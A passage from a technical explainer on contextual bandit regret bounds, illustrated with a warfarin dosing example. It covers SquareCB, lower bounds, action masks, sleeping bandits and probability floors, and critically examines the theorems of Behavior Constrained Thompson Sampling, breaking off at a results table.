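If the predictions are right, the expected regret from this patient is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.091 × 0.4 ≈ 0.056. If the high dose really works 90% of the time and the other predictions are right, the expected regret is about 0.202.

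The proof limits this loss by the prediction error. Write f(a) for the true expected reward of dose a, a\* for the truly best dose and e(a) = ŷ(a) − f(a) for the error. Then, whatever the true rewards are,

f(a\*) − Σ p(a) f(a) ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) Σ p(a) e(a)².

To see why, substitute ŷ − e for f on the left-hand side, which turns it into

Σ p(a) g(a) + [ Σ p(a) e(a) − e(a\*) ] − g(a\*).

The first sum is the loss from giving doses with worse predictions. Each dose other than b contributes g/(K + γg), which is less than 1/γ, so the sum is at most (K − 1)/γ.

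For the bracket, use the fact that mu ≤ (γ/4)wu² + m²/(γw) for any numbers m and u and any positive w. Apply it to each dose with u = e(a), w = p(a) and m equal to the factor that multiplies e(a) in the bracket. That factor is p(a) for the other doses and p(a\*) − 1 for the best one. Adding up the results shows that the bracket is at most

(γ/4) Σ p(a) e(a)² + (1/p(a\*) − 1)/γ.

If a\* is not b, then 1/p(a\*) is K + γg(a\*), and the last term equals (K − 1)/γ + g(a\*). The g(a\*) cancels the −g(a\*) above, leaving (K − 1)/γ. If a\* is b, then g(a\*) is zero and p(a\*) is at least 1/K, which gives the same bound. The total is at most 2(K − 1)/γ plus the error term, slightly smaller than the claimed bound.

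The cancellation explains the form of the rule. A dose predicted to do poorly might be the best one, and the less often the system tries it, the longer the mistake can last. The rule lowers the dose's probability just slowly enough to limit that risk. In the example with the underrated high dose, the inequality (with 2K) gives 0.300 + 0.164 = 0.464, which is above the actual value of 0.202.

Now sum over all patients. Suppose the regression method guarantees that its squared errors on the doses actually given add up to at most E. Such guarantees require the true reward function to belong to the class of models that the method fits. Then

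expected regret ≤ 2KT/γ + γE/4 = √(2KTE), with γ = √(8KT/E).

For linear models, Foster and Rakhlin use a regression method for which E is d log(T/d), or about 600 with 117 weights and 20,000 patients. The bound on expected regret is then about 8,500. Their own theorem holds with probability 1 − δ and has larger constants, so its bound is about 27,800 at δ = 0.05. This bound exceeds the maximum possible loss of 20,000, but it becomes informative after roughly 44,000 patients, compared with 7.5 million for OFUL. SquareCB's bound is of order √(dKT) and OFUL's is of order d√T, so SquareCB's is smaller here, with three doses and 117 weights, but OFUL's would be smaller if there were more actions than weights.

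The drawback is that the algorithm never stops exploring. In this example γ is about 28, so it always chooses each dose with probability at least 1/(3 + 28), or 3.2%. On average, at least 640 of the 20,000 patients receive the dose predicted to be worst for them.

SquareCB updates its model after every patient. When patients come from one stable population, Simchi-Levi and Xu's FALCON algorithm reaches the same rate with ordinary batch regression, refitting the model only about log T times. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends this approach to large action sets and shows that any exploration rule that meets its condition for batch regression also works with regression that updates continuously. *Policy optimisation* methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, also reach the optimal rate, according to *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual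 Bandits* (2026).

### What a richer model costs

A more flexible model class is more likely to contain the true reward function, but it takes longer to learn. For a finite class F of reward models, SquareCB's regret is of order √(KT log|F|). For infinite classes, Foster and Rakhlin show that the best achievable rate in T depends on how many models are needed to approximate the class to a given accuracy. For neural networks with suitably limited weights, this rate is T^(3/4).

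The optimal rate is far worse if the hospital assumes only that similar patients have similar chances of success. With 39 features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is T^(40/41). Regret per patient then falls like T^(−1/41), so halving it takes about two trillion times as many patients. The regret is sublinear, but the improvement is too slow for any hospital to notice.

Optimism also becomes unreliable. Foster and Rakhlin point out that UCB and Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to the number of models in the class, while SquareCB's bound depends on the logarithm of that number. UCB and Thompson sampling do automatically benefit from a clear gap between the best action and the others, but this benefit is limited for rich classes. Foster and Rakhlin construct a class of at most √(2T) models with two actions, no noise and a gap of at least 1/4 in every context. Every algorithm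 has an expected regret of at least √T/16 on some problem in this class.

### Why regret of order √T is unavoidable

Even the simplest bandit problem has a lower bound on regret of order √T. Suppose the hospital will treat T = 10,000 patients and has no useful features. The low dose works for 50% of patients, and the medium dose works for either 50.5% or 49.5%. The two possible success rates for the medium dose differ by one percentage point, which is 1/√T.

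Suppose the system had the medium dose's outcomes for all 10,000 patients, which is more information than it could ever collect. There would be about 5,050 successes in one case and 4,950 in the other, with a standard deviation of 50 in both. The best possible test is to conclude that the medium dose is better if there are more than 5,000 successes, and this is wrong about 16% of the time in each case. For any test, the two error probabilities add up to at least about 0.32.

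A bandit algorithm's choices serve as such a test. Giving the medium dose to more than half of the patients counts as a guess that the medium dose is better. If the guess is wrong, at least 5,000 patients received the worse dose, which loses 0.005 expected successes per patient, or at least 25 in total. The expected regrets on the two problems therefore add up to at least 0.32 × 25 = 8, so at least one of them is 4 or more.

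The same calculation works for any large T and gives a lower bound on regret of about 0.04√T. EXP4's upper bound also grows as √T, but its constant is much larger. With "always low" and "always medium" as its two policies, EXP4 has an upper bound of about 167 for this problem, so the best possible guarantee is between 4 and 167.

With K doses, one of which is slightly better, the system can try each on only about T/K patients. It then cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about √(K/T), so regret is of order √(KT). For linear rewards, *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a lower bound of order √(dT). This bound can be understood by dividing the patients into d groups, each with its own unknown difference between two doses. Each group has T/d patients and adds regret of about √(T/d), so the total is about √(dT). *Active Learning for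 Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that the result needs T to be at least d², which is 13,689 patients for 117 weights.

The unavoidable regret rises to d√T when an action can set d quantities independently, each between −1 and 1. *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts a proof by Lattimore and Szepesvári in which every weight is either 1/√T or −1/√T. The system cannot reliably learn any of the signs within T rounds, and each one adds about √T to its regret.

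### Where the rates stand

Several recent papers have closed gaps between upper and lower bounds. For N policies, Kale reduced the upper bound to order √(KT log(N/K)) in 2014, but the best known lower bound was √(KT log N/log K). Seldin explains this lower bound by splitting the rounds into log N/log K independent bandit problems, with a policy for every combination of best actions. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved that Kale's rate is optimal in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. They hide one slightly better policy in one of about K/2 groups, so the system has to examine the groups one by one.

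In their construction, the policies' recommendations react to the system's earlier choices. Chase and colleagues conjecture that the same limit holds when the recommendations don't react this way, which would be the more natural case for a hospital. With 4 actions and 1,000 policies, the old upper and lower rates already differed by only about 5%.

Unlike EXP4, algorithms that use an optimisation oracle don't need to store every policy. When outcomes are arbitrary, earlier versions had worse regret rates than EXP4, first T^(3/4) and then T^(2/3). *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) matches EXP4's √(KT log N) up to a logarithmic factor, provided that contexts come from a stable distribution and the system can draw extra samples from it. In the dosing example, ignoring the constants in both bounds, the logarithmic factor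 outweighs the better rate until there are several billion patients.

For linear rewards, the answer depends on whether the actions' features can react to earlier outcomes. If they cannot, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) matches upper and lower bounds almost exactly. Jin (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets*, treats the case where they can, and finds that regret rises by a factor of K^(1/4) when there are no more actions than weights. With three doses, that factor is about 1.3. Jin's algorithms are impossible to run at this scale, since they would have to track a number of predictors with hundreds of digits. (Jin discloses that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an AI model, helped develop some of the proofs.)

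| Setting | Best possible rate, up to logarithms of T | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| N policies, arbitrary outcomes | √(KT log(N/K)) | whether the limit holds when recommendations don't react to the system |
| Linear rewards, features fixed in advance | √(dT log K) | very small logarithmic factors |
| Linear rewards, features that react, K ≤ d | K^(1/4) √(dT) | an algorithm that is fast enough to use |

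*Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends SquareCB to choosing several actions at once, and again the lower bound matches up to logarithmic factors. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Li and Gu, 2025) replaces T in the main term with the total noise over all rounds, which makes the bound smaller when outcomes are nearly repeatable. None of these results removes the √T for ordinary noisy outcomes.

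### Every inferior action needs repeated trials

The √T limit concerns the hardest problem for each T. Lai and Robbins's logarithmic lower bound concerns one fixed problem as T grows. It covers bandits without contexts and algorithms that do well on every problem in a class, meaning that regret always grows more slowly than any power of T. Such an algorithm must keep trying every inferior action. If an inferior dose works at rate m and the best dose at rate m\*, the expected number of patients who receive the inferior dose is, for large T, at least about

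ln T / kl(m, m\*), where kl(m, m\*) = m ln(m/m\*) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − m\*)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, kl, measures how quickly outcomes at rate m rule out a rate of m\*. The table shows the resulting numbers when the best dose works for 70% of patients. They are approximate because the theorem describes the limit of large T.

| Inferior dose works for | Trials in 10,000 patients | Trials in 1,000,000 patients |
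|---|---|---|
| 60% | 408 | 612 |
| 30% | 27 | 41 |
| 10% | 12 | 17 |
| 1% | 8 | 12 |

The reason is that a bad record could be bad luck. After n patients, results typical of a 10% dose are about exp(n × kl) times less likely if the dose works slightly more than 70% of the time. If the system stops trying the dose well before n reaches ln T/kl, the probability of being misled is much larger than 1/T. A misled system withholds the best dose from nearly everyone, so its regret is proportional to T. Multiplying that regret by the probability of being misled gives an expected regret that grows like a power of T, which the theorem's condition rules out.

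The theorem applies to harmful actions too. If the action set includes an overdose, and the class includes problems in which the overdose is the best choice, every algorithm that does well on the whole class will keep giving patients the overdose. It does so less often as evidence accumulates, but the expected number of patients who receive it grows without limit as T increases. With a reward of 0 for any failure, the counts in the table are also the same whether a patient's clotting merely leaves the safe range or the patient bleeds to death.

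An algorithm can avoid these trials by never giving the overdose. Its regret is then proportional to T on any problem in which the overdose is best, so it no longer does well on the whole class. A hospital that knows such problems cannot occur loses nothing. Contexts can also reduce the need for trials, because patients who should receive a high dose provide information about its effects on others, if the model connects the two groups. Neither kind of knowledge lowers SquareCB's minimum of 640 patients in 20,000, which applies to every dose that remains in the action set, including one the hospital already knows to be harmful.

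## When rules fix which actions are allowed

The simplest way to stop a bandit algorithm from trying an overdose is to remove it from the list of actions the algorithm can choose. A hospital might forbid the high dose for anyone who is over 80 or has kidney disease, and software can apply that rule before the system chooses. Engineers call this filter a mask and the actions left for a given patient the allowed set. The system then never makes the repeated trials of the high dose on those patients that Lai and Robbins's bound would otherwise require.

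A mask requires a rule someone can write down in advance. A rule the system infers from examples may be wrong, and a limit on harm cannot be turned into a mask until someone knows which doses exceed it.

### OFUL inside an allowed set

OFUL works with a mask unchanged because Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues let the set of available actions change arbitrarily from round to round. In each round, OFUL takes the action with the highest optimistic value in the current set.

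The proof compares different doses in only one step, which uses the fact that the chosen dose's optimistic value is at least as high as the best dose's. Let bₜ be the allowed dose with the highest true expected reward for patient t. OFUL could have chosen bₜ, so this inequality still holds with bₜ as the best dose, and the loss compared with bₜ is at most 2ρw. The rest of the proof concerns only the doses patients received, so Theorem 3 holds for any sequence of allowed sets.

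In the earlier example, OFUL chose the high dose over the medium one, whose confidence width was 5 points. If a rule forbids the high dose and the low dose looks worse, OFUL gives the medium dose, and the loss compared with the best allowed dose is at most 10 points.

Forbidding a dose for only some patients does not change the bound. Forbidding the high dose for everyone removes its 39 weights, which lowers the bound for 20,000 patients from 185,000 to about 135,000, still too high to be informative. SquareCB's inequality also holds for each patient when the choice is limited to allowed doses, with K equal to the number of doses allowed for that patient. SquareCB then assigns a forbidden dose probability zero instead of at least 3.2%.

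The mask must remove forbidden doses before OFUL chooses. Suppose instead that OFUL chooses among all the doses, and a separate program replaces any forbidden dose with "no dose". Suppose also that the high dose is forbidden for a group of patients who share no weights with anyone else. OFUL gets no data on the high dose in this group, so its uncertainty about that dose never shrinks. Once it has learned enough about the other doses, it selects the high dose every time, and every patient in the group gets no dose. If the low dose works for 60% of them and "no dose" works for 10%, the regret is 0.5 per patient for as long as the system runs.

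The sets of allowed actions can be arbitrary, but they must not carry information about outcomes that the model lacks. Suppose a nurse removes the high dose for patients who look frail, and frailty is not one of the 39 recorded features. If the medium dose works for 70% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones, it does worse than the model predicts when the high dose has been removed. The noise no longer averages zero given the dose chosen, so the confidence set loses its guarantee. Recording frailty as a feature would fix this.

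### The cost of restriction

The bound looks the same as before, but the comparator is now the best allowed dose. Let aₜ\* be the best of all K actions for patient t. Adding and subtracting the value of bₜ gives

Σ [μ(xₜ, aₜ\*) − μ(xₜ, aₜ)] = Σ [μ(xₜ, bₜ) − μ(xₜ, aₜ)] + Σ [μ(xₜ, aₜ\*) − μ(xₜ, bₜ)].

Regret against the best of all actions equals regret against the best allowed action plus the total reward lost because of the restriction. The loss is zero for each patient whose best action is allowed and positive for every other patient. Learning can reduce only the regret against the best allowed action.

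Suppose the rule removes the best dose for 10% of patients and reduces expected successes by 0.2 for each of them. Over 10,000 patients, the loss is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 expected successes, however well the system learns. The table combines this loss with the earlier illustrative bound of 2√T.

| Patients (T) | Bound on regret against best allowed dose | Cost of restriction | Sum | Sum per patient |
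|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 0.022 |

Regret against the best of all actions therefore grows at least linearly with the number of patients, because the average loss per patient tends to at least 0.02 instead of zero.

This loss is measured in units of the reward, which may not reflect the reason for the rule. Suppose the high dose works for 80% of a group and the medium dose for 60%, but the high dose also causes a fatal bleed in one patient in 500. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, forbidding the high dose lowers the expected reward by 0.2 per patient. If the medium dose causes no fatal bleeds, that amounts to 100 lost successes for each death prevented. A hospital may well accept that loss to prevent a death.

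The hospital may be unable to estimate how much the rule lowers the success rate, because it gets no data on the high dose from patients who are barred from receiving it. If other patients still receive that dose, the linear model can extrapolate from them. If nobody receives it, the confidence width for that dose never shrinks, and the data are consistent with any success rate from 0 to 1.

### Zero regret under a bad rule

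Regret against the best allowed action can be zero even when the rule restricting the actions harms patients. In the earlier table of five patients, patient E had a 90% chance of a good outcome with no dose and 60% with the low dose, which the system gave. If the hospital requires every patient to receive some dose, the low dose becomes the best allowed action. The regret for patient E drops from 0.3 to zero, and the total for all five patients drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The patients receive the same treatments as before, but the 0.3 is now a loss due to the restriction and no longer counts as regret.

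A rule can also allow a dangerous action. Suppose a common antibiotic makes the high dose unsafe, and the rule's writers overlooked this interaction. If the reward records the resulting bleeds, the system can discover the danger only by giving patients the dose. If the reward records only clotting in the first week and the bleeds come later, the high dose may appear to be the best allowed action. The system can then give it to every patient on the antibiotic and have no regret.

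A third problem arises when the rules respond to what the system does, which OFUL's bound allows. Suppose the system makes a poor choice, a patient bleeds badly, and the hospital withdraws the medium dose for everyone. From then on, the comparator can't choose the medium dose either. Later patients who would have done best on it are worse off because of the system's earlier mistake, but regret against the allowed set excludes their losses because they come from the restriction.

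For these reasons, a hospital should separately report how much reward it loses by restricting the actions, where it can estimate this. It should also review the rule itself on medical grounds, because a regret bound can't replace that review.

### Sleeping bandits

Sometimes an action is unavailable for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a drug being out of stock. Theorists call this the sleeping bandit problem. Much of the research on it leaves out patients' features but, like EXP4, allows arbitrary outcomes. A single action no longer works as a comparator for the whole horizon, because it may be unavailable in some rounds.

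One solution is to compare the system with the best rule for choosing an action from each available set. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (Saha, Gaillard and Valko, 2020) does this for sets drawn at random, independently of the outcomes. The best rule then ranks the actions by total loss and always takes the available action with the lowest. Four actions have 24 possible rankings, so EXP4 can treat each ranking as a policy, with a regret bound of about 504 for 10,000 patients. But 20 actions have more than 10¹⁸ rankings, which is too many to store.

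Faster algorithms keep one weight per action and, like EXP4, divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which now depends on stock levels. If the medium dose is in stock for half of the patients and the system chooses it 60% of the time when it is, the correct divisor is 0.3. The system has to estimate this divisor, and a small error can greatly change the result. Earlier work estimated availability and choice separately, which led to regret of order (KT)^(2/3). Saha and colleagues estimate the two together and prove a bound of 16K²√(T ln T) + 1 if each action's availability is independent of the others'. With four actions, this bound becomes informative after about 900,000 patients.

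Schneider and Zimmert (2024) drop the independence condition in *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions* and prove a regret bound of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee a better order than √(KT) even when every action is always available, so random availability worsens the best possible rate by at most logarithmic factors.

A dose's outcome doesn't depend on which other doses were in stock, so Schneider and Zimmert's algorithm uses each observation for every set that contains the dose. The difficulty is that the system's current probabilities depend on the same past sets it uses to estimate how often each dose comes up. They therefore divide the rounds into blocks and freeze a copy of the probabilities for each block. The system randomly discards some observations to keep the chance of learning about a given dose constant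 within the block, and it estimates that chance from separate rounds.

These results apply better to stock shortages than to clinical rules. If the hospital forbids the high dose to patients with kidney disease, the available set and the outcome both depend on the patient, which violates the assumption that they are independent. OFUL can handle such rules because its model includes the patient's features.

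### Actions that are available only briefly

A more general version lets an opponent choose both the sets of available actions and the outcomes. Even sublinear regret against the best ranking is then computationally hard to achieve, so Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, use a weaker comparator. For each action, they add up the system's loss minus that action's loss, only over the rounds in which the action was available.

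The SB-EXP3 algorithm gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the estimated regret against it, and chooses among the available actions in proportion to their weights. The weights of unavailable actions stay unchanged. With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret against every action is at most √(2 ln K × ΣAₜ), where K is the total number of actions and Aₜ is the number available in round t. For 20 combinations of drug and dose, of which three are available for each of 10,000 patients, this bound is about 424. If all 20 were available for every patient, it would be about 1,095.

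If A is the largest number of actions available in any round, the bound is of order √(TA ln K). The previous best bound was larger by a factor of K, and no algorithm can do better than order √(TA). Nguyen and Mehta also analyse a second algorithm, whose bound is of order √(T√(AK)). When all actions are always available, this equals the first bound without its logarithmic factor.

These bounds grow with the total number of rounds T, however rarely an action is available. In the example with 20 combinations, suppose one is available for only 300 patients. A bound of 424 does not rule out losing a full success on every one of those patients.

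Nguyen and Mehta prove that this weakness is unavoidable in general. For any algorithm with an optimal guarantee of order √(TA), there is a problem where one action's regret is proportional to the number of rounds in which it was available.

A hospital treats a million patients. A standard drug is always available and has a loss of 0.5 per patient. The hospital also tries 40,000 new drugs, each of which is available for one batch of 25 patients and then disappears. Suppose the system's expected regret is guaranteed to be at most 10,000 against every drug. (SB-EXP3 meets this condition, with a bound of about 6,500.)

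1. Imagine first that every new drug always fails, with a loss of 1. Each use of a new drug then costs 0.5 compared with the standard one. To keep its regret below 10,000, the system can use new drugs on at most 20,000 patients on average.
2. That is half a patient per batch, so in at least one batch the expected number of uses is at most one half. The system therefore has at least a 50% chance of never trying that batch's new drug.
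3. Now change only that drug, so that it always works and has a loss of 0. Until the system tries it, everything looks the same as before, so the chance of never trying it is still at least 50%.
4. If the system never tries it, it loses 0.5 on each of the 25 patients, or 12.5 in total. The expected regret against this drug is therefore at least 6.25, a quarter of the number of patients who could have received it.

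The guarantee of 10,000 still holds, because 12.5 is far smaller. Longer batches would not necessarily reveal the good drug, because a system with small total regret can run only a limited number of trials in all. If the system could observe the outcomes of all available drugs, as in the related "sleeping experts" problem, it could limit each drug's regret to the order of the square root of the number of rounds in which that drug is available.

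The proof works only if the number of drugs grows with the horizon, so it doesn't show that a system with four fixed doses must fail this way. It also doesn't cover algorithms whose bounds grow quickly with K. But it is a reason not to rely on an overall guarantee when the right treatment is available only occasionally.

### Restrictions over a course of treatment

When one dose affects the next decision, as in weekly adjustments, the problem becomes reinforcement learning. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) study the case in which the system learns each patient's allowed actions for every situation before treatment starts. Regret is measured against the best plan that uses only those actions. Contextual bandits are the special case with a single step.

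For S possible patient states, A actions, H steps and N patients drawn at random, their bound is of order √(SAH³N), ignoring logarithms, which matches the best possible rate without restrictions. An earlier bound had an additional term of S²AH⁴. With 10 states, 4 actions and 12 weekly steps, that term alone is about 8.3 million, which exceeds the largest possible loss until there are about 690,000 patients. The new bound would fall below the largest possible loss after 480 patients if its constant were 1, but the constant in the proof is 750, which raises that number to 270 million.

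Knowing the restrictions in advance can greatly reduce regret. Chen and Zhang report that if the system learns which actions are allowed only when it reaches each state, the best possible regret is at least of order √(HN × 2^(A/2)). With 20 actions, 2^(A/2) is 1,024. A hospital planning a course of treatment should therefore tell the system beforehand what it will forbid at each stage.

### Floors and ceilings on probabilities

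A less strict rule limits how often the system may choose an action. Researchers who test health apps often keep each action's probability between a minimum and a maximum so that they can later measure whether the intervention works. If an app sends a walking suggestion almost every time, there are too few cases without one for comparison.

Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, calculate the limits from the study's power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. If an app sends a message with probability p, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). This is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows rapidly as p approaches 0 or 1. The desired power requires p(1 − p) to be at least some number q, so the floor and ceiling are

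(1 − √(1 − 4q))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 4q))/2.

For example, a study might follow 20 users for 90 days, with one decision per user per day and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. For 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, q is about 7.85/(1,800 × 0.2²) = 0.109, so the floor is about 12.5% and the ceiling 87.5%. If the effect is smaller than about 0.13 standard deviations, q exceeds 0.25 and no probability gives 80% power. As the number of users grows, the power guarantee holds for any algorithm that keeps its probabilities between the floor and ceiling, even one designed to make the effect hard to detect.

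The comparator in this setting is a clipped oracle, which chooses the better action with the ceiling probability. The identity for the loss from restriction still applies, but the loss now arises in every round in which the actions differ in expected reward. With a ceiling of 90% and a difference of 0.2 between the two actions, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per decision, or 200 over 10,000 decisions. A mask that reduced the expected reward by 0.2 for a tenth of the patients had the same total loss.

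Yao and colleagues prove that, for OFUL, clipping the probabilities is enough to preserve the regret rate against the clipped oracle. Other algorithms may need a wrapper. The main wrapper in their paper draws one action from the algorithm's own probabilities and another from the clipped ones, with the draws linked so that they agree as often as possible. If they agree, the app takes that action and the algorithm learns from the outcome. If they differ, the app takes the second action and hides the outcome from the algorithm, though the researchers keep it for their analysis. The algorithm therefore sees only data that its own choices could have produced.

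If the original algorithm has a regret bound of R(T), the wrapped one has an expected regret of at most

R(π_max T) + (1 − π_max) T,

where π_max is the ceiling. Against the clipped oracle, the bound is R(π_max T) alone. With R(T) = 2√T, a ceiling of 90% and 10,000 decisions, these bounds are about 1,190 and 190. The additional 1,000 assumes that every forced choice loses a full unit of reward. With a difference of 0.2 between the actions, the forced choices would cost at most 200.

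Yao and colleagues tested these methods only in simulation, using a model of HeartSteps, an app that sends walking suggestions. They simulated 1,000 studies with a target of 80% power, and only the clipped algorithms reached it. Clipping the BOSE algorithm reduced users' walking by about 100 steps a day. The power guarantee was less reliable when the analysis omitted an important feature of the treatment effect, and one clipped algorithm's power fell to about 40%.

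A floor makes sense for walking suggestions because an unhelpful message does little harm. In the dosing system, a 10% floor on every dose would give the high dose to at least 1,000 of 10,000 patients on average, including those it endangers. A hospital that wants a floor should therefore apply its mask first and set the floor only among the remaining doses. A ceiling cannot replace the mask, because a 5% ceiling on the high dose for frail patients would still let the system give it to about 500 of every 10,000 of them.

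## When the rules are learned from examples

A mask needs a rule that someone can write down, and a hospital may not have one. A senior doctor may be able to judge whether a proposed dose is acceptable for a patient without being able to state the rule. In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) propose an algorithm for this situation, with a focus on systems that have a "significant impact on our daily life". Their examples include a parent who wants to keep some films from a child and a doctor who wants to withhold an effective drug because it would lower a patient's quality of life.

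### Teaching first, then use without feedback

The algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS), has two phases. In the first, the system queries a teacher N times. Each time, it receives a case and proposes an action, and the teacher answers 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if not. From these answers the system fits a linear model of permission for each action, as ordinary Thompson sampling does for reward. It can choose its proposals by Thompson sampling or at random.

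In the second phase, the system makes T real decisions. For each patient, it

1. draws a list of weights from the reward model and calculates a sampled reward for every action;
2. draws another list from the permission model and calculates a sampled permission for every action;
3. takes the action with the highest value of σ × sampled reward + (1 − σ) × sampled permission;
4. observes the reward and updates the reward model.

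The designer chooses σ, a weight between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the noise constant in OFUL's bound. According to VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics*, IBM's demonstration of the film recommender let parents set this balance with a slider. The teacher is absent during the second phase, so the system gets no feedback on whether it has broken the rule, and the permission model stays as it was at the end of teaching.

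Suppose first that the system knows all rewards and permissions exactly. Every allowed action then scores at least 1 − σ, and every forbidden one at most σ. With σ anywhere between 0 and 1/2, BCTS would therefore behave exactly like a mask, and changing σ within that range would have no effect. Above 1/2, the rule only penalizes forbidden actions rather than excluding them. At σ = 0.75, for example, BCTS chooses a forbidden dose if its expected reward exceeds that of the best allowed dose by more than 1/3.

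The permissions are only estimates, and the system redraws them for every patient from a distribution that no longer narrows. If σ is 0 and patients come from one stable population, the chance of a violation is the same for every patient, so the expected number of violations grows in proportion to T. The growth is also proportional to T for other values of σ below 1, because a forbidden action can always get a high enough permission by chance. A figure caption in the paper describes the violations as sublinear for every σ below 1, which cannot be true over a long horizon.

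### Theorem 1: regret against the best reward

The paper's first theorem compares BCTS with a policy that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, whether or not the rule allows it. With probability 1 − γ, regret is at most

σ C(T) + (1 − σ) c T ‖μ\* + μᵉ‖, where C(T) = (dγ/z) √(T^(1+z)) (ln(T) d) ln(1/γ).

c is the greatest length of any context, z is a tuning parameter between 0 and 1, and μ\* and μᵉ are the largest weights in the reward and permission models. C(T) is meant to be Agrawal and Goyal's bound for ordinary Thompson sampling. The second term is linear in T whenever σ is below 1. This is reasonable because the comparator is not bound by the rule, so regret against it includes the reward lost by following the rule.

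The factor γ ln(1/γ) in C(T) can't be right. It tends to zero as γ does, so the guarantee would become stronger as the required confidence rises. With d = 39, z = 0.1 and 20,000 patients, C(T) is about 5.2 million at γ = 0.05 but only 0.7 at γ = 10⁻⁹. At the smaller γ, a system that starts with no knowledge would be almost certain to lose less than one success across all 20,000 patients. In the version of their paper that BCTS relies on, Agrawal and Goyal give a bound of order (d²/z)√(T^(1+z)), ignoring logarithms (they write ε for z). So the γ is most likely a misprint for the exponent in d², and the stray d after ln(T) probably belongs inside the logarithm. Correcting both leaves the rate in T unchanged.

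Another problem is that the second term contains the norm of the sum of the two models' weights. If both models have the same weights μ, this norm equals 2‖μ‖, which is zero only if all the weights are zero. So the theorem does not generally recover the ordinary Thompson sampling bound when the reward-driven and constrained policies are close, although Balakrishnan and colleagues say it does.

The proofs are in an earlier version of the paper, where Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) start from the difference μ\* − μᵉ and then replace its length with the sum of the two largest lengths. That step is valid, since a difference is never longer than the two lengths added together, but it discards the information about how close the policies are. (The printed theorem also has a minimum for μᵉ where the definition and the proof have a maximum, which looks like a simple misprint.)

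As printed, the second term is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing when σ is at most 1/2. If the permission model predicts 1 for at least one case, then c‖μᵉ‖ is at least 1. If r is the highest expected reward of any action, then c‖μ\*‖ is at least r. The second term is therefore at least (1 − σ)(1 + r)T. When σ is at most 1/2, this is at least rT, and no system can lose more than rT.

Going back to the difference would make the bound informative, but the proof does not support that version. It subtracts the system's mixed score from the best reward, whereas regret is the best reward minus the reward of the action taken. Suppose the best dose for a patient has an expected reward of 0.8 but is forbidden, and the system gives no dose, which has a reward of 0 and a permission of 1. The regret is 0.8. At σ = 0.25, the mixed score is 0.75, so the proof's formula gives 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05.

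The proof also applies Agrawal and Goyal's result to the reward part of BCTS. That result covers choices made by sampled reward alone, but BCTS chooses partly by what is permitted, so it may collect very different data.

### Theorem 2: regret against a mixed optimum

The second theorem changes the comparator to the policy that maximises σ\* × reward + (1 − σ\*) × permission, where σ\* is the ideal weight. With probability 1 − γ, regret is at most

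max(σ\*, σ) C(T) + max(1 − σ\*, 1 − σ) C(N).

This is sublinear in T. With σ\* below 1/2, the comparator satisfies the rule, so regret does not include the reward lost to the restriction, just as when the comparator was the best allowed dose.

The second term, however, depends on the number of teaching examples N, not on the number of patients T. If σ = σ\* = 0 and N = 1, the first term is zero, and so is C(1), because ln 1 = 0. The theorem would then guarantee that a system taught with a single example follows the rule perfectly forever, and each further example would weaken the guarantee. The error is in the proof itself, which adds up the permission errors over the N teaching rounds, although the system is supposed to match the comparator over the T rounds of use.

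If the average loss per patient in use equals the average loss per query in teaching, the second term should be (T/N) × C(N). This term falls as N rises but grows linearly with T, so the claim of sublinear regret fails when the amount of teaching is fixed. For the claim to hold, the amount of teaching would have to grow with the number of patients.

The theorem also fails when σ differs from σ\*, even with perfect information. Suppose σ\* is 0.25, the hospital sets σ to 0.75, and a forbidden dose has an expected reward of 0.8 while "no dose" has 0. The system scores the dose at 0.6 and "no dose" at 0.25, so it always gives the dose. The comparator, which uses σ\*, scores the dose at 0.2 and "no dose" at 0.75, so the regret is 0.55 for every such patient, however long the system runs. The proof's step with the two maxima holds in general only if σ and σ\* are equal.

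Neither theorem bounds the number of violations. Balakrishnan and colleagues call that number the "behavioral error" but study it only in experiments. A corrected Theorem 2 could give such a bound if σ = σ\* is below 1/2 and every patient has at least one allowed action. Each violation then adds at least 1 − 2σ to the regret on the mixed objective, so the number of violations is at most the regret divided by 1 − 2σ, or twice the regret at σ = 0.25. Because the regret would be linear in T, this would limit the rate of violations, but their total could still grow with T.

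### Films: an easy rule to follow

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested BCTS on film ratings and warfarin records, comparing it with an agent that knows the exact rule and applies it as a mask. The table gives the average number of violations over five runs, after 100,000 teaching examples. There were 50,000 decisions about films and 20,000 about warfarin.

| Agent | Films, Thompson teaching | Films, random teaching | Warfarin, Thompson teaching | Warfarin, random teaching |
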